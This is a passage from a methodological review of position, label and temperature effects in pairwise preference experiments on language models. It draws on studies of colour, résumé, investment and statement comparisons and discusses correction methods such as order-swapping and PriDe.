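| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

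Every row starts above 50 per cent, ends below it, and crosses it only once. The models favoured the first slot when both options were good and the second when both were poor, although they switched at different tiers. If the favoured slot in each tier were a coin toss, a row would show this pattern 3 times in 16, so all seven rows are unlikely to show it by chance. The evidence is still narrow, because each colour figure comes from a single pair of colours. The tiers also differed in more than quality. For example, the Harsh colours were mostly dark.

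These effect sizes apply only to near ties, because Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither option won consistently. At temperature 0, all three models chose the same slot at least 98 per cent of the time in every colour tier, so swapping the colours almost always changed the answer. When the researchers compared options from neighbouring tiers, the models chose the higher tier significantly more often.

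These opposite leans largely cancel out when the data are pooled. Across the four résumé tiers, Llama 3 8B chose the first candidate 43 per cent of the time on average, but within each tier it chose one position at least 82 per cent of the time.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard from its training data, so coming first helps good options and hurts poor ones. They did not test this idea, and they say it does not easily explain the results with three options.

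### Three options and a preference for the middle

With three colours, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku again chose the first one most often in the highest tier, 81 and 61 per cent of the time respectively. In lower tiers, they sometimes favoured the last colour and sometimes the middle one. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour 83 per cent of the time in the Plain tier but the last colour 64 per cent of the time in the Harsh tier. Claude 3 Haiku showed roughly the opposite pattern, choosing the last colour 80 per cent of the time in the Fair tier and the middle one 69 per cent of the time in the Harsh tier.

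The preference for the middle was strongest in GPT-4o-mini's résumé choices, where the model picked the middle candidate 86, 92 and 82 per cent of the time in the three lower tiers. Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle. Among Fair colours, for example, it chose the first 40 per cent of the time, the last 49 per cent and the middle only 10 per cent.

Each set of three options appeared in all six possible orders. Showing each list only once forward and once reversed would take fewer trials, but the middle option would stay in the middle both times, so GPT-4o-mini's preference for the middle position would look like a preference for that option.

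Yin and colleagues also ran a test with four colours, showing each model all 24 orders four times at temperature 0. All three models still favoured some positions over others. The test used only one set of colours per model, so it is weak evidence of how the effect changes as lists grow.

### Position, gender and names

In another 1,024 comparisons per model, one candidate had a man's name and the other a woman's. For each tier, a model's favoured slot is the one it chose more often in same-gender comparisons. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured slot 92.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 93.6 per cent when both names were of the same gender. The figures were 84.3 and 87.6 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86.5 and 89.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B. (The main text of the paper gives 72.3 per cent for Llama's mixed comparisons, but its results for the separate tiers match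 the 86.5 in the appendix.)

The models also chose women more often than men, in roughly 55 to 61 per cent of the mixed comparisons at temperature 1. The position effect was larger than this gender effect in every tier, except when Claude 3 Haiku compared the best résumés. In that tier, it chose the woman 71 per cent of the time and the first candidate 55 per cent.

This comparison probably understates the effect of gender, because the gender figures are averages over the two orders, and a strong position effect pulls them towards 50 per cent. In the second-highest tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 41 per cent of the time when she came first and 94 per cent when she came second, which averages to 67 per cent. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.17, or 76 per cent. The position effect *b* is −1.55 on the same scale, so position still had more influence than gender, but not by much.

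With the weakest résumés, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second candidate, so its choices across the two orders were split exactly evenly between men and women. It may still have preferred women, but too weakly to override the position effect. An audit that only averages over the two orders could therefore miss gender bias in a model with a strong position effect.

Individual names also affected the choices. All were common American names, chosen to avoid signalling race or ethnicity. In the three-way résumé comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, when an even spread would have given each name 32. It also chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. Yin and colleagues think these preferences explain why the position effect was weaker for résumés than for colours in three-way choices by Claude 3 Haiku and Llama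 3 8B. Any strong preference reduces the influence of position, even one unrelated to the candidate's merits.

### Investment menus with easy and hard choices

Those tests used only close pairs, so they can't show how the effect changes with distance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* deliberately varied the distance. Its models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to reply "A" or "B". For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters directly, so random sampling did not affect the results.

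Each model saw three kinds of portfolio pairs, 180 of each kind, in both orders. In a dominance pair, one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, so the choice was easy. In a trade-off pair, the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier. In an equal-utility pair, the two portfolios had the same value according to a utility function fitted to the model's own choices.

| Model | Flip rate, dominance | Flip rate, trade-off | Flip rate, equal utility | Probability of the favoured slot, identical options |
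|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4% | 36% | Over 99% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 9% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 14% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 15% | 59% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 16% | 39% | Over 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 18% | 27% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20% | 53% | 99% |

None of the 1,260 dominance pairs flipped, compared with 14 per cent of the trade-off pairs and 42 per cent of the equal-utility pairs. After the researchers removed the position effect, the average strength of preference in log-odds was 6.1 for dominance pairs, 4.2 for trade-off pairs and 1.8 for equal-utility pairs. The last figure is well above zero because the fitted utility function only approximates the model's choices, so many of the equal-utility pairs were not exact ties. This helps explain why more than half of them did not flip.

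The last column comes from a separate test that offered each of 170 portfolios as both Option A and Option B in the same question, so any lean was due to the slot or its letter. Gemma 4 favoured the second slot, and the other six models favoured the first. Among commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each chose one slot over 99 per cent of the time. These leans are harmless here because the investor gets the same portfolio either way.

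A model's tendency to favour one position when the options are identical poorly predicts its flip rate on real choices. Gemma 4 almost always chose the second of two identical portfolios, but it had the lowest flip rate on trade-offs. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first of two identical portfolios only 58 per cent of the time, yet its flip rate on trade-offs was three times as high as Gemma 4's. The flip rate depends on how strong the position effect is relative to the preference. With the risk term held fixed, a one-percentage-point rise in expected return raised Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.04.

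Dividing each model's average position effect by this sensitivity expresses the effect in units of return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as raising an option's expected return by about 4.5 percentage points. The equivalent increase was 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B. For Gemma 4, being listed first had the same effect as lowering the expected return by about 0.4 points. These are averages over many menus, and ranking all seven models by them gives a different order from ranking them by flip rate.

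One reason is that the position effect was not constant. Qwen 3 14B's tendency to favour one position when the portfolios were identical implies an average *b* of more than 7, but its average over the trade-off menus was 1.4. Position may therefore matter more in near ties both because there is less preference to overcome and because the position effect can be stronger. Identical options could be a special case, though, if a model detects that they are the same and defaults to "A".

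The direction of the effect could even change within one model. On the menus designed to estimate risk attitudes, Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first slot, with an average *b* of 0.30. On ten random samples of menus, it leaned towards the second, with an average of −0.99. The results varied little across the random samples, so the reversal came from the kind of menu the designers selected. In Qwen 3 14B, the lean towards the first slot weakened as the average risk of the two portfolios rose. Because all of these models avoid risk, this resembles the shift that Yin and colleagues found as their options got worse, but other models in the study did not follow this pattern.

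### A model from September 2026

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports the only swap experiment here on a model released in the second half of 2026. The experiment used much larger sets of pairs and tested JEV 1.13, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September. A user gives JEV a passage and a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. JEV compared statements that Americans had written in surveys, so its answers are judgments about texts, not choices between outcomes.

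In the first study, JEV judged which of two explanations of interest rates was more knowledgeable. The 1,402 explanations formed 28,040 pairs. In the second, it compared 30,280 pairs of predictions about what would happen if the US government did not raise its debt ceiling, and judged which prediction in each pair was more uncertain. JEV judged each pair in both orders and could also rate the two statements equal.

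The flip rates were 8.8 per cent in the first study and 8.5 per cent in the second. The net lean differed more. In the first study, JEV's probabilities shifted by 0.036 towards the second statement, while in the second study they barely shifted, moving 0.003 towards the first. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that JEV leans towards the first option, the opposite of the lean in the first study.

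Denney and DiGiuseppe also sorted the pairs in the first study by the probability that JEV gave to its chosen answer. They left out ties.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Number of pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 37% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

A chosen answer could have a probability below 0.50 because "equal" was a third possible answer. The least certain fifth of the pairs produced about 84 per cent of all the flips. None of the 12,103 pairs on which JEV was most certain flipped. This is the same pattern as in the investment menus, although the task was different and the model was a new kind of system.

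When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent JEV 493 comparisons twice in exactly the same form, it picked a different winner in 1.4 per cent of them. Some of the 8.8 per cent would therefore have occurred without a swap. Most swap experiments need a baseline like this to be interpreted properly.

The flips had little effect on the final ranking. Scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98, because each statement took part in about forty comparisons and most of them were not close. An 8.8 per cent flip rate is a minor problem when ranking 1,402 statements, but it matters more when determining which of two particular statements the model rates higher, especially if they are similar.

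The same paper has less direct evidence about two other recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Human raters had made 460 judgments on some of the interest-rate pairs. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-6 Luna picked the first statement about 20 per cent more often than the raters did, and that Qwen3.8-27B picked it about 21 per cent less often. These figures come from only one order, so they could reflect the raters' own position effects or real disagreements about the statements. When asked which of two European parties was more right-wing, GPT-6 Luna chose the second party more often than expert ratings implied, so its lean, like JEV's, seems to depend on the question.

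Averaging over the two orders can make a model's probabilities more or less accurate. Denney and DiGiuseppe measured calibration error, the gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share of those answers that match the human raters. Averaging reduced this error from 0.145 to 0.114 for GPT-6 Luna, but increased it from 0.071 to 0.109 for JEV and from 0.011 to 0.049 for Qwen3.8-27B. Averaging moves probabilities towards one half, which probably helped GPT-6 Luna because it tends to be overconfident. The other two had less overconfidence to correct. These differences are uncertain because the test used only 243 distinct pairs.

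### Why flip rates differ so much

The flip rates in these experiments run from zero on the dominance pairs to nearly 100 per cent on the colours at temperature 0. Much of this range comes from the choice of pairs. In the extended Bradley–Terry model, a pair flips when the absolute value of its score gap is smaller than the position effect *b*. If *b* is held at 1 and a study's score gaps are normally distributed around zero, about 8 per cent of pairs flip when the standard deviation of the gaps is 10, 20 per cent when it is 4, and 68 per cent when it is 1.

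JEV's results allow a similar calculation with real data. The least certain fifth of pairs in the first study flipped 37 per cent of the time, while the rest flipped less than 2 per cent of the time. If half of the pairs had been that uncertain, the overall flip rate would have been about 19 per cent instead of 8.8 per cent.

Lech Mazur's benchmark, in which language models compare lightly edited stories, had a median flip rate of 45 per cent in April 2026. We would expect a high rate because light edits produce stories of similar quality. The figure therefore can't be applied to all the choices a language model makes, and JEV's 8.8 per cent can't be used as the error rate for a set of close calls.

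A preference study that concentrates on close pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues' did, would therefore also have a higher flip rate than one that used all possible pairs of the same outcomes. To compare two studies, a reader needs the flip rate at several levels of closeness, as in the JEV and investment tables.

Results differ between models even on the same pairs. In the investment study, flip rates on equal-utility pairs ranged from 27 per cent for Gemma 2 9B to 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama flipped more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. Claude 4 Sonnet leaned more strongly than any of the smaller models in the two lowest colour tiers, though not in the two highest. These comparisons cover only a few models, and the researchers picked some of the pairs separately for each one, so they do not establish a trend with model size in either direction.

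The format of the question also changes the position effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* repeated its tests with the same portfolios in a compact, table-like format. Ministral 3 8B's probability for its favoured slot fell from 96 to 64 per cent, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 60 to 76 per cent. A researcher therefore cannot use a position effect measured with one template to correct answers from another.

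Finally, some flips are due to chance. If a model chooses the kayak with probability 0.7 in either order, and the researcher samples one answer per order, the two answers will differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though position has no effect. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem. Otherwise, the researcher can take many samples in each order, or send identical prompts twice and compare how often the answers flip with how often they flip when the order is swapped, as Denney and DiGiuseppe did. Without such a comparison, position effects cannot be separated from randomness in single sampled answers.

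### What a swap leaves unexplained

A swap experiment can show that order changed the answer, but not why. In many templates, swapping two options changes their letters, which can have an effect of their own. It also changes what the model has already read when it reaches each description. Most language models process text from left to right, so they read the second option in the context of the first, but not the other way round. A model might judge the second option against the first, or it might give extra weight to whatever it read last. Either could produce the same change in its answer.

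A flip also doesn't show whether the model had a preference to begin with. Yin and colleagues took more samples at temperature 1 and found a significant preference in eight of their twelve colour pairs, so at least some of those flips did more than break a tie between equally preferred colours.

The position effect may arise because a model that must answer with a single letter can't think the choice through. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this by asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, *b* rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0.72 to 2.13. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.30 towards the first slot to 1.14 towards the second. The models also became more sensitive to the portfolios, which offset part of the increase, but being in the favoured slot was still worth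 more expected return than before. The researchers suggest that a written explanation may justify a choice that position has already influenced. The study left out models trained to reason at length, so the result may not apply to them.

The same paper showed that training can remove the position effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk. A version trained without a penalty for treating the two orders differently chose the first option 57 per cent of the time. A second version, trained with that penalty and on more examples, chose it 49.9 per cent of the time and had almost no measurable position effect. Both versions showed the intended attitude to risk, so in this model the position effect was separate from the preference over portfolios. The researchers tested this only on portfolio menus like those used in training, and removing the effect did not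 show what had caused it.

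## Experiments that change the labels

When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it answered "A" in both orders for some pairs of outcomes. The model may favour the letter A or whichever outcome comes first. Swapping the outcomes cannot show which, because the first outcome in their template is always labelled Option A. Newer studies often keep labels tied to positions in this way. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks which of two situations is morally worse and presents each pair in both orders, but the situation shown first is always labelled Situation 1.

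### Separating the place from the letter

A researcher can separate the two effects by varying place and letter independently. This takes four prompts per pair instead of two, and in two of them the list starts with B. The table gives invented rates at which a model chooses the kayak over the horse.

| | Kayak has the letter A | Kayak has the letter B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak comes first | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
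| Kayak comes second | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The position effect is the difference between the two row averages, 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The label effect is the difference between the two column averages, 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The usual template produces only the 0.80 and the 0.40, as in the earlier kayak example, and their difference of 0.40 is the sum of the two effects. In log-odds, the *b* of 0.90 from that example is the sum of 0.24 for being listed first and 0.66 for being labeled A.

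The two effects can also cancel. If a model favored the first position by 0.30 and the letter B by 0.30, the kayak would win equally often in both of the usual prompts, and the researcher would see no effect.

The calculation assumes that being listed first has the same effect whichever letter the list starts with. A list that starts with B is unusual, and if the model relies more on position in such a list, the design underestimates the effect of the letter A.

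### The case for letter bias

The best-known argument that an option's letter matters more than its position comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on questions with correct answers. Moving every correct answer to A raised the score of Meta's LLaMA 30B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 53 to 68 per cent, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41 per cent. Zheng and colleagues proposed that a model gives some letters extra probability regardless of the options' content.

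Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's success rate on MMLU varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the variation. But removing the letters also changed how the model had to answer, which may explain part of the drop. The position of the correct answer also mattered for several models. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the variation on two of the three tests, which suggests that the effects of letter and position had partly cancelled out.

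### Estimating and removing the letter prior

Zheng and colleagues also introduced a correction called PriDe. It treats the probability of each answer letter as a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{letter}) \propto \text{prior for the letter} \times \text{belief in the option under that letter}$$

The researcher rotates the options so that each one appears once under every letter, then averages each letter's log probability across the rotations. Because every letter has held the same options, any remaining difference between letters comes from the model's prior over the letters.

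In the kayak example, the model answers "A" with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, and "B" with 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and converting back gives 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.71 and 0.29. Dividing the first prompt's probabilities by this prior and rescaling again gives the kayak 0.62. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result, because with two options the log-odds of the prior equal *b*. The "letter prior" therefore includes any position effect, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

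PriDe saves money because the researcher can estimate the prior on about 5 per cent of the questions and apply the average to the rest, which then need to be asked in only one order. When Ok and colleagues later applied PriDe to tests with three or more options, the answers that flipped were spread about a third less unevenly across letters, but the flip rate barely changed. This may be because the lean differs from question to question, so an average prior corrects some answers too much and others too little.

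The method also needs the probabilities of the answer letters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that commercial services rarely expose them, so reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. Zheng and colleagues estimated the probabilities for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to each question, but the extra sampling uses up much of the method's saving.

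### Evidence that place matters too

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, changed the option letters and the option order separately. One of their six tests, Winogrande, asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, so it offers two options, as a preference question does. The table shows how often each model's chosen word changed.

| Model | Only the letters swap | Options swap places and keep their letters | Usual swap |
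|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

The usual swap changed almost every answer from the three Llama 2 models, which makes them look identical. The other columns show that the smallest model followed the option's position, while the two larger ones followed its letter. All three scored below 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so their preferences between the words were probably weak. Across the six tests, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 cases.

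*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also concludes that the bias depends mainly on an option's position and less on its label. Models saw the four answer options from questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges, but not the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9 per cent of the time with Latin letters, 10 per cent with Cyrillic letters and 9 per cent with numbers. The rate for the last option varied more, at 42, 48 and 31 per cent respectively.

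That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because A and 1 are both the first label in their series. A model that favours D because it ends a series could favour 4 for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues made similar replacements in 2023 and also saw no marked change, but they took this as evidence of letter bias. The same kind of result cannot support both explanations, and telling them apart requires putting the labels out of order.

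### Judgments with no right answer

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, did this in a task closer to preference elicitation. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets and the order of their labels independently. They also varied the wording and whether the model had to explain its answer. The labels were either the letters A, B and C or the symbols #, % and *.

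With letters, GPT-4 chose B over C 74 per cent of the time and the first of the two sets 54 per cent of the time. With symbols, it chose % over * only 54 per cent of the time but the first set 73 per cent of the time. If the answers were spread evenly over the conditions, these averages imply the following rates:

| Labels | Chosen when first | Chosen when second |
|---|---|---|
| B, against C | 78% | 71% |
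| %, against * | 78% | 31% |

GPT-4 mostly followed the letter when the labels were B and C, but the position when they were % and *, so switching to unfamiliar symbols replaced one bias with another. A study that always listed B before C, and % before *, would have missed this difference because it would have found the same 78 per cent with both kinds of label. In Llama 3.1, the symbols did not even weaken the label effect. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help either.

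Yes/no questions add a further complication because their labels have meanings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to answer "no" to both. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), its lean was −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first. Reversing the order showed that −0.70 of this came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from its being listed second, which implies a lean of −0.49 when "no" is listed first.

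Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and varied which label stood for which verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning, had hardly leaned towards either word in the yes/no version, but with neutral labels it had a pull of about 0.4 towards the affirmative verdict, whether the labels were letters, numbers or plus and minus signs. Changing labels cannot remove this pull, because one of the answers is always affirmative. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

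Huang's data also show that labels can change the position effect. The same model could favour the first option with one pair of labels and the last with another.

### Names and everyday words

A candidate's name is also a label, since it is unrelated to the quality of the résumé. The strong name preferences that Yin and colleagues found in Claude 3 Haiku may partly reflect surnames. The model's two least popular candidates in three-way comparisons were Nicole Harris and Andrew Harris, while Stephanie Clark and Joshua Clark were both among the top four. The researchers also swapped names while keeping details such as the address fixed, to check that the name itself was responsible.

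GPT-4o-mini chose all 30 names about equally often. This is weak evidence that it had no favourites, because the counts were more even than chance would normally produce. A model that chooses by position will also pick every name equally often if each name appears equally often in each position. In comparisons of two résumés, from which Yin and colleagues left out cases where one résumé dominated, GPT-4o-mini showed a small preference among the men's names.

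In Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, published in May 2026, Daniel Alonso asked 42 models to choose between everyday words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", with no further context. The models saw 30 pairs in both orders, ten times each. On average, they chose the first word 67.5 per cent of the time. They also chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 91 per cent of answers, "smooth" over "rough" in 88 per cent and "quiet" over "loud" in 87 per cent.

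Individual models differed widely. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B chose the first word 82 per cent of the time and had almost no preference between the words. Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose the first word 48 per cent of the time but had strong word preferences. Across all the models, "triangle" and "oval" were chosen equally often, which could happen because models follow the order or because their opposite preferences cancel out.

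Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favour labels that are common in text, which would explain why GPT-4 preferred B to C. Alonso's data give this idea little support, at least for ordinary words. The more common word was preferred in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and the difference in frequency explained about 5.5 per cent of the variation in preferences. Context mattered much more. After a sentence about coffee served without milk, the share choosing "bitter" rose from 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. A model may be responding to sweetness rather than to the word "sweet", but either way, a researcher who used such words as labels would give one option an advantage.

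### Random identifiers

Chawla and colleagues randomly assigned identifiers to the options in their pairwise comparisons. This breaks the link between an option's label and its position, and on average no option benefits from a favoured label. The model can still favour certain labels, but this adds noise to the results rather than a systematic bias.

That noise shrinks the measured preferences, just as averaging over the two orders does. If a label effect of 2 replaces the position effect in the earlier example of X and Y, the model chooses the better option with probability 0.95 when it has the favoured label and 0.27 when it has the other, or 0.61 on average.

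Random labels also make each estimate less precise. With twenty answers and labels redrawn each time, the standard error in this example is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 8 if each option had the favoured label exactly ten times. Balancing the labels is therefore better than drawing them at random when a study has only a few answers per pair. Brucks and Toubia balanced theirs by using every combination of order and label. They recommend this because averaging over the combinations removes both biases, although it takes twice as many prompts as the usual swap.

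How often the researcher draws new labels matters even more. If a pair keeps the same labels for all twenty answers, the result will be close to either 0.95 or 0.27, and collecting more answers will not correct it. If an option keeps one label throughout the study, any advantage from that label becomes part of the option's fitted score. When the labels vary, recording them lets the researcher add a label column to the logistic regression, next to the one for position.

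Fresh random labels do not by themselves create cycles if the label effect is the same size for every pair. The averaged probability still rises with the score gap, so the choices fit a single ranking apart from sampling error. This supports Chawla and colleagues' view that the inconsistencies they found were not a by-product of labelling. They also found the inconsistencies when they analysed each wording and order separately. A label effect that varied from pair to pair could still contribute to the inconsistencies.

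## Repeated sampling and temperature

Random labels add noise to preference data, and so does randomly sampling each answer. Researchers control the sampling noise through the temperature and the number of samples.

### How temperature acts on a one-letter answer

Because temperature divides the model's token scores, it also divides the log-odds of the two letters. If *u* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, then

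$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{T}$$

Suppose the score for "A" is 0.4 higher than the score for "B". The model then answers "A" 60 per cent of the time at *T* = 1, and 69 per cent at *T* = 0.5, where the log-odds double to 0.8. At *T* = 0 it answers "A" every time, as it would if the scores differed by only 0.01. Answers at temperature 0 therefore show which letter has the higher score, but they don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

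Buchanan and Foster show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this sampling rule is equivalent to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise. Temperature sets the size of the noise, so halving it has the same effect as doubling every Bradley–Terry score.

The same temperature can produce very different amounts of randomness in different models. In one investment study, a given rise in expected return moved Gemma 4 31B's log-odds about 38 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.03 to respond as sharply to changes in return as Gemma does at 1.

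A model can also give some probability to tokens other than the two letters. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B gave those other tokens about a quarter of its probability. If one of them is the most likely token, every answer to that prompt at temperature 0 is invalid, whereas some answers at temperature 1 are still valid.

### Why position effects look largest at temperature 0

If a model has a preference Δ for an option and a position effect *b*, the log-odds of choosing that option at temperature *T* are (Δ + *b*)/*T* when it comes first and (Δ − *b*)/*T* when it comes second. Changing the temperature therefore leaves the relative strength of Δ and *b* the same, but it changes the probabilities a lot. The table shows this for the kayak, which the model in the earlier example chose over the horse 80 per cent of the time when the kayak came first and 40 per cent when it came second.

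| Temperature | Kayak first | Kayak second | Difference | Order-averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 45% | 22 points | 0.56 |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31% | 63 points | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 16% | 83 points | 0.58 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.50 |

At temperature 0, the answer depends entirely on position when the options are nearly tied, and the average no longer shows the preference for the kayak. When the preference is stronger than the position effect, temperature 0 hides the position effect instead. With Δ = 2 and *b* = 1, the model at *T* = 1 chooses the better option 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 73 per cent when it comes second, but at *T* = 0 it chooses that option 100 per cent of the time in both orders.

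In the colour experiments by Yin and colleagues, which used near ties, models chose the favoured slot between 60 and 98 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The 60 per cent result was not significantly different from an even split. At temperature 0, all three models chose the favoured slot at least 98 per cent of the time in every tier, so a researcher who tested only at that temperature could not have distinguished a weak preference for a slot from a strong one.

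With three colours, the models stopped choosing the less likely positions at low temperature. Llama 3 8B chose the middle Fair colour 10 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini went from choosing the middle Plain colour 83 per cent of the time to always choosing it.

Temperature 0 helps studies that take only one answer in each order, because it removes most of the flips due to chance. But it discards information about how strong a preference is, so Yin and colleagues sampled repeatedly at temperature 1 to look for weak preferences.

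### Repeating a prompt and varying it

Repeated sampling reduces sampling error. If a model chooses the kayak with probability *p*, the standard error of the observed share after *n* independent answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.8, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for ten answers and 1.3 points for a thousand. But if all thousand prompts list the kayak first, the estimate of 0.80 is precise only for that order. The probability averaged over orders is 0.60, and more answers to the same prompt will not reduce the 20-point difference.

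The same applies to wording. Suppose the probability of choosing the kayak averages 0.60 over many suitable wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between wordings. Two hundred answers to one randomly chosen wording estimate that average with a standard error of about 11 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. With the same number of prompts, ten answers to each of twenty wordings reduce the error to about 4 points.

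Test–retest reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements made in the same way. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated identical requests to JEV, 98.6 per cent of the winners stayed the same, and the probabilities from the two passes had a correlation of 0.998. When the statements swapped places, 8.8 per cent of the winners changed. Chance variation between runs cannot explain most of these changes, because even allowing for sampling error, no more than about 3 per cent of winners would change without a swap. A model can have high test–retest reliability and a clear position effect, since one that always answers "A" gives the same answer each time a request is repeated.

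Higher reliability does not mean greater accuracy. Denney and DiGiuseppe also reproduce results from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT whether tweets were about content moderation. Two runs agreed on 95 per cent of the tweets at temperature 0.2 and on 92 per cent at temperature 1. Agreement with trained human annotators was slightly lower at temperature 0.2 (70.2 per cent) than at temperature 1 (72.8 per cent).

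*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, tests repetition and rewording separately. The first test gives the model the same pair of films ten times at temperature 0 and requires an average consistency of at least 0.95. The second repeats the whole ranking procedure five times and requires an average rank correlation above 0.80. A third compares rankings across different wordings. A model that always picked the film listed first would pass the first test, so the other tests are also needed.

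Even at temperature 0, identical prompts sometimes get different answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes this to how providers group requests into batches, to reduced numerical precision and to other variation on their servers. Some GPU computations also give slightly different results from run to run. For a one-letter answer, these differences should matter mainly when the two letters have almost equal scores.

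### The temperature and sample-size checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues usually sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. To check these settings, they fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures and with different numbers of samples. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The number of samples had a larger effect, at least for GPT-4o, and they concluded that it matters more than temperature for estimating preferences.

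That conclusion makes sense for near ties, because the estimate for a pair can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 with one answer in each order, but can take 21 values with ten. Noisy early answers can also affect which pairs the procedure selects next.

The choice probabilities may have changed despite the high correlations. A correlation stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number, and changing the temperature does roughly that. If options X, Y and Z have scores of 3, 2 and 0 at temperature 1, their scores at temperature 0.5 are 6, 4 and 0. The correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, but the probability of choosing X over Y rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

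In a Thurstonian model, temperature can also change the standard deviations without changing the means. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations only for the means, so such a change would not show up in them.

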